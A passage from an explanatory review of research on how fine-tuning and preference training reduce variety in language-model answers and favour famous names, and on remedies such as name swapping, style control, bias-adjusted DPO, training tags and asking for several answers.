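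Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model's answers less varied. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt match, or how similar they are on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that, on either measure, the gap between a model and the source of its training examples is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the source to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, for instance, the average similarity of the model's answers can differ from the source's by at most 0.1. A model that has learned its examples well must therefore give answers about as varied as those examples.

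Their experiments support this. Of four small assistants that their developers had already trained, three repeated answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people do. After enough fine-tuning on real survey responses, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some of the assistants started out more varied than human programmers and others less varied, and training moved both groups towards the human level.

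Supervised fine-tuning passes on whatever variety its examples have, and many of OLMo 3's examples came from other companies' assistants. Some came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had learned from human raters. If those raters favoured typical wording or famous names, OLMo 3 could have picked up that bias from the example answers, and someone comparing training stages would attribute it to supervised fine-tuning. Human raters could also be wrongly blamed for a loss of variety during DPO. Zephyr's preference data came from GPT-4's judgments, and GPT models judged some of the pairs for OLMo 3 Instruct, so such a loss in these models is not evidence about human raters.

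Some of the lost variety is also no loss to users, because it consisted of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated how much of the narrowing remained among correct answers alone. It was 83% for following precise instructions and 57 to 64% for mathematics, but less than 10% on one set of programming tasks, where the model had mostly stopped making varied mistakes. Stories can't be checked this way, but an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so quality rose as variety fell, at least by that judge's preferences.

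### How much preference training accounts for

Dividing the loss during preference training by the total loss up to the end of that stage gives a rough estimate of preference training's share of the narrowing. The share is 6% for OLMo 3 Think, 38% for OLMo 3 Instruct, about half for Zephyr's answers to Liu's questions, and zero for Tulu 3. It is also zero for both families when an outside model scores their stories. In small open models, preference training accounts for between none and about half of the narrowing, depending on the model and the measure. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for at least as much in every case. The largest companies may get different results because they train bigger models on more human preference data.

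No comparable share exists for famous names. Nobody has tested whether a model's preference for a famous restaurant over an equally good obscure one grows from checkpoint to checkpoint. The OLMo study makes it likely that models learn what is famous from the original training text. The results from 20 models' stories suggest that later training can lead models to favour a few names for reasons unrelated to fame. Whether raters also add a preference for fame is unknown.

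Even with perfect data, the share of the skew that comes from preference training would depend on β. In the earlier example, the model recommended the famous restaurant 70% of the time before preference training. With raters who leaned 55–45 towards that restaurant and β = 0.1, training raised the rate to 95%, so it contributed 25 of the 45 points above an even split. At β = 1, the same raters and starting model give 74%, and preference training contributes only 4 of the 24 points.

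## Ways to reduce the bias

Developers can try to reduce the bias when they collect preference data, fit a model to it, or train and use the assistant. At every stage they can overcorrect, because fame and reputation are sometimes evidence of reliability.

Whether an assistant should ignore a source's fame matters most for questions with a right answer. Suppose a national newspaper and a neighbourhood blog contradict each other, and exactly one is right. If the newspaper's claims are right 80% of the time and the blog's 50%, and their errors are independent, an assistant that sides with the newspaper will be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for one that has learned to ignore the source's name. Other requests, such as where to have dinner, have many good answers. If the restaurants are equally good, ignoring fame does no harm and users hear about more of them. But it makes recommendations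 worse if the restaurants differ in quality and fame is the assistant's only evidence of how good they are.

### Hiding and swapping names

Chatbot Arena hides which models wrote the answers, but some users ask a model its name. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a filter discards these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes. The video leaderboards count only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names.

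These measures hide who wrote an answer, but a restaurant's name is part of the answer. Developers could replace it with "Restaurant 1". In Huber's peer-review experiment, showing no author's name avoided both the penalty for the novice and the bonus for the Nobel laureate. But a rater who can't see the restaurant's name can't tell whether the model made the restaurant up. One person could check the facts with the names visible while another compares the answers with the names hidden, though this takes more work. For a medical question, hiding the source would remove evidence that a careful rater should use.

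Having raters judge each pair with the names both ways round does not by itself remove the bias from the training data. Suppose the texts describe a famous restaurant and an obscure one, and the famous name wins 55% of the time on average. A reward model trained on all those choices will still learn to favour it. Developers can prevent this by copying choices instead. When a rater prefers text X with the famous name to text Y with the obscure one, developers add a second pair in which X has the obscure name and still wins. The famous name then wins exactly as often as it loses. The counterexamples in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by contrast, always put the unwanted feature in the losing answer, which led to overcorrection. Copying choices makes sense only when both texts are true of both restaurants. It also teaches the reward model to ignore fame in cases where fame is informative.

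### Asking raters what they know

Ordinary rating forms could ask which of the names the rater already knew, as proposed earlier for a name-swapping experiment. Suppose raters who know only the famous restaurant choose it 62% of the time, while raters who know neither choose it 52% of the time. Both groups read the same texts about the same restaurants, so a difference in quality can't by itself explain the ten-point gap. Some of the gap may still reflect knowledge, since a rater who has eaten at the famous restaurant has evidence that the others lack. The form could also ask whether the rater has been there or only heard of it. These questions would take a few seconds per comparison, but no published study appears to have tried them on preference data.

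Developers can also choose raters with relevant expertise. When a question has a right answer, a specialist can check the claim and rely less on the source's name. Expertise is not always enough, though, since the laureate's name also swayed Huber's highly cited reviewers. For restaurants, the experts are probably locals, who know the obscure places but may favor them. LMArena has a leaderboard for expert-level questions, which make up 5.5% of its prompts, but it selects them by specificity and depth of reasoning and does not test what the voters know.

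### Allowing ties

Suppose 70 of 100 raters see no difference in quality between two answers, but the form doesn't allow ties, so they have to choose, and they split 42–28 in favour of the famous restaurant. The other 30 do see a difference and favour the same restaurant 18–12. The total is 60–40. If the reference model was evenly split, training at β = 0.1 can turn that 60% into 98% of the finished model's answers.

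If the form allows ties and all 70 choose that option, the result depends on how developers count the ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer gives 53–47, which would grow to 77%. Discarding the ties leaves 18–12, which is 60–40 again, so in this example allowing ties and then discarding them doesn't change the result.

Letting raters mark two answers as tied reduces the bias only when they notice that they have no real preference. If a familiar name makes one answer feel better, the rater will not consider the pair tied. Some raters may also choose a tie to avoid reading closely. The evidence that offering a tie option matters comes mainly from opinion surveys, where adding "I don't know" considerably changes the distribution of answers.

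### Checking whether raters agree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated AI answers, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful requests were. The researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the same person had rated two similar items at least 15 points apart. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

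In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. In simulations of the small groups of raters typical of preference data, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

Filtering out inconsistent raters can change a verdict without improving it. Someone who gives every request 100 points is perfectly consistent, so the filter may keep strict raters partly because their scores stay near the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also found that raters' demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency. Developers therefore can't screen for it in advance and have to spend part of their budget on repeating questions, though a small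 sample may be enough.

Checking consistency by showing raters the same comparison twice would miss a steady bias towards famous names. A rater who always picks the famous restaurant is consistent, so removing erratic raters could increase the share of biased ones. Swapping the names between the two showings would let the check catch this bias. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a similar test of wording in PluriHarms and found that 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between requests that meant the same thing but used different words.

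### Adjusting for length and style

Developers can also leave the choices as they are and estimate how much an unwanted feature contributed to them. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for how rarely people see an item, whereas this adjustment corrects for how they respond to a feature once they see it. The best-known example is style control on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced. Like the analysis of Search Arena votes, it adds differences between answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, here to remove the effect of style from each model's score. For length, the difference is

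(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and a further step puts all features on a common scale. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

| Feature | Coefficient with all features included | Coefficient with length left out |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
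| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

With all the features included, a model with a one-unit lead in length would win about 56% of the time against an equally strong model. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Leaving out length more than tripled the coefficient for lists, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Similarly, if researchers added a measure of how famous the names in an answer are but had no good measure of accuracy, the coefficient for fame could include some of the effect of accuracy, and adjusting for fame would remove that part too. LMSYS acknowledges this problem for length, since a long answer may be better because it explains its reasoning.

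A later version, Arena's *Sentiment Control*, also controls for emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena suggests that the very negative answers did well because some users had asked the model to make fun of them. Those users wanted a harsh answer, so treating its tone as style would remove real quality. Controlling for fame could cause the same problem when users ask for a famous restaurant because it is famous.

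The right adjustment can also vary with the task. In August 2025 LMArena stopped adjusting its main search leaderboard for style after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control, so readers can see how much it matters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time but, like Arena's, not for fame. Loading time is an easier case because it is unrelated to an answer's content.

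A reward model scores each answer from its text, so it can learn to reward length or fame directly, even if developers add a separate term for them. A leaderboard mostly avoids this problem because it gives each model one overall score, so differences between that model's own answers help show the effect of length.

### Adjusting for raters' biases during training

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, address this problem with a method called bias-adjusted DPO. Developers first name a feature that they don't want the model to learn from. The method then gives rater k a bias, θ_k, and assumes that

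log-odds(k chooses A over B) = R(A) − R(B) + θ_k × (d_A − d_B)

where d is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. As in ordinary DPO, the rewards come from the tuned model's own probabilities. Training estimates the biases along with the rewards, and developers drop the biases when it ends.

Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good, but θ is 1 for every rater, so answers with the feature win 73% of the time. At the start of ordinary DPO, every comparison has the same weight, 0.5, so the model moves towards the feature because it wins more often. Once bias-adjusted DPO has estimated θ correctly, a win for the feature has a weight of 0.27 and a win against it has a weight of 0.73. Wins for and against the feature then have the same total weight, 0.73 × 0.27, so their effects cancel. When both answers have the feature, or neither does, bias-adjusted DPO treats the pair as ordinary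 DPO would.

Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method on planted biases. They added a signature to the end of each answer in a public dataset, using first names that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters then voted on pairs of answers, some of which differed only in the name. The raters had an average bias of about 1 towards women's names and towards names associated with Black Americans. The table shows how often the model signed with each kind of name, for the version that estimates one shared bias per feature.

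| Model and type of name | Before preference training | After DPO | After bias-adjusted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, women's names | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen 0.5B, Black-associated names | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 8B, women's names | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama 8B, Black-associated names | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |

Across both versions of the method, bias adjustment removed 81 to 95% of the shift that DPO caused, with no loss of quality as measured by a reward model. The test favoured the method because the simulated raters followed the formula that the method assumes. The method worked less well for race on the smaller model. A third of the raters had the opposite racial bias, so their votes partly cancelled the others' and the method underestimated the average bias.

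The researchers also used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 choices, excluding ties, by 227 real raters. Ordinary DPO lengthened the smaller model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens, while bias-adjusted DPO lengthened it to between 335 and 341. Across both models, the bias adjustment removed 45 to 51% of the added length.

Some longer answers are more useful, so removing all of the lengthening would not necessarily have been better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore also measured how much better each model predicted raters' choices when two answers differed in length than when they didn't. A model that relies too much on length should have an advantage when the lengths differ. For the smaller model, this advantage was 13 percentage points after DPO and between zero and two after the adjustment. R-DPO, an older method designed to address length, removed 77 to 89% of the lengthening, but the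 advantage became negative, which suggests that the model learned to prefer short answers.

The results for formatting were less clear. Raters favoured formatted answers about as strongly as long ones, but DPO did not clearly make the models use more formatting, so there was little increase for the adjustment to remove. The adjustment did reduce formatting's advantage in predicting choices, from 7 points to almost zero for the smaller model and to about 3 for the larger one.

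### Separating merit from a shared bias

Ferrara and colleagues proved that votes can show how biased raters are relative to one another, but not how biased they are as a group. If every rater overrates answers with famous restaurants by the same amount, the votes look exactly as they would if those answers were better by that amount.

Developers therefore have to decide how much of the lean to treat as merit. The 55–45 lean from earlier corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that names both restaurants equally often, the tuned model will name the famous one 88% of the time if developers treat the whole gap as merit, 73% if they treat half of it as merit, and 50% if they treat it all as bias. By default, the method roughly keeps the reference model's rate, so if that model already named the famous restaurant 70% of the time, the tuned model would still name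 it about 70% of the time. Developers can set a different target, but they can't determine the right one from the votes.

Ferrara and colleagues point out that a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased could settle whether raters prefer well-known options for their merit or their fame. For restaurants, these judgments could come from blind tastings, and for sources, researchers could check how often each one is right. Recording how familiar each rater is with the options would also help, but it would not separate merit from a preference for fame that all raters share.

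The experiments covered signatures, length and formatting, but not fame. Developers could apply the method to fame by marking answers that name an entity with more than a certain number of Wikipedia page views. However, a famous name may be relevant to an answer's quality, unlike a signature. The method also removes only the biases that developers declare. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of the two biases they had planted, the method removed part of that bias and none of the other.

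### Preserving variety in training

Other methods try to stop training from making answers too alike, whatever the raters preferred. For example, if raters split 60–40 between two answers, preference-matching regularisation aims to keep that split in the model's answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that intervenes earlier, when the base model learns from text.

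A separate language model labels passages of the training text with short tags for the topic, setting, people and places. The base model learns to write tags and then text that fits them. During supervised fine-tuning, the model again sees tags before each example answer, but it is not trained to predict them. It learns how to answer well given a set of tags, while its choice of tags stays close to what it learned from the much larger body of text. When a user makes a request, the model writes tags first and then the answer.

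Springer and colleagues asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured variety by the entropy of eight attributes, such as the main character's name and the location.

| Model size (parameters) | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
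| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Springer and colleagues report up to six times less loss of variety, with the best result in the largest model. Average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within 1.4 points of those for ordinary fine-tuning. The main drawback is that developers have to tag the text and train a new base model on it. When the researchers added tags only during fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter model reached just 7.06. They did not test preference training, which could narrow the choice of tags again.

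A model could name a wider variety of restaurants and still favour famous ones. The tags preserve the base model's choices, and that model's training text mentions famous restaurants far more often than obscure ones.

### Asking for several answers

Users can get more variety from a finished model by changing the request. Verbalized Sampling, the prompting method that Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their study of typical wording, asks for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each. If a user asks for one joke about coffee, a model that strongly favours its most typical answer will tell the same joke again and again. Asked for five jokes with probabilities, the model's most typical reply is itself a range of jokes. Users can also ask for answers that each have a probability below 10%, although this did not make Zephyr's stories less predictable in *Is the Judge Its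 Twin?*

Zhang and colleagues report that, in creative writing, asking a model for several answers at once produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety of meaning as asking for a single answer. Human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. The method recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, and more capable models gained more. Quality fell when the researchers asked for too many answers.

The method can also bring back a preference for fame. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name American states with probabilities, its answers, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. These answers were more varied than repeatedly naming California and Texas, but the states people write about most still came up most often.

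Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested whether including the probabilities improves on just asking a model for all the answers it can think of. They added up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divided by the highest possible total. The table shows the results for 50 answers. Its last column uses an instruction closer to the original, placed in the system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before the user's request).

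| Questions and model | List only | List with probabilities | Original-style instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers, Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% | 79.2% |
| Fixed set of answers, GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.6% |
| Open-ended, Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% |

Adding probabilities helped in only one of the four cases, and the original-style instruction never beat a plain list. Putting the instruction in the system prompt explains part of its poor result, because plain lists also did worse when requested there. The reported gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times was over single answers, so this comparison doesn't contradict it, but it suggests that much of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues found that their method also beat lists, using other models and a measure of variety that excluded quality. Liu and colleagues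 took their quality scores for open-ended questions from a reward model, which may itself undervalue unusual answers.

Asking for a long list can also lower the quality of the answers. On a set of open-ended requests, with a randomly chosen model for each, 50 single answers included about 14 distinct ones and had an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for everything at once gave about 28 distinct answers with an average quality of 3.7, and quality fell further down the list. Someone looking for a restaurant may accept a few weaker suggestions for more choice, but a question about the dose of a medicine needs the right answer, and a longer list mostly adds wrong ones. When such a question comes with a fixed set of options, PopDebias can instead adjust the model's probabilities to offset fame, although it too can penalise an option that is famous for good reason.

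Asking a model to state probabilities may be more useful for questions about what people think. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B where travellers from one airport would go. Repeated requests for a single destination produced almost no variety, while one request for a distribution produced a wide range. In *CogGym* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated distributions were closer to people's answers than distributions built from asking it ten times, with a median divergence of 0.11 against 0.29 on text tasks. Some of that difference arises because ten answers are a rough sample. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found a similar advantage for general-purpose models, but models built to simulate human behaviour tended to do better when researchers sampled their answers. An assistant that can estimate how opinion divides could tell a user that most people prefer the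 old town for food but a large minority prefer the suburbs, instead of giving only the majority's view.
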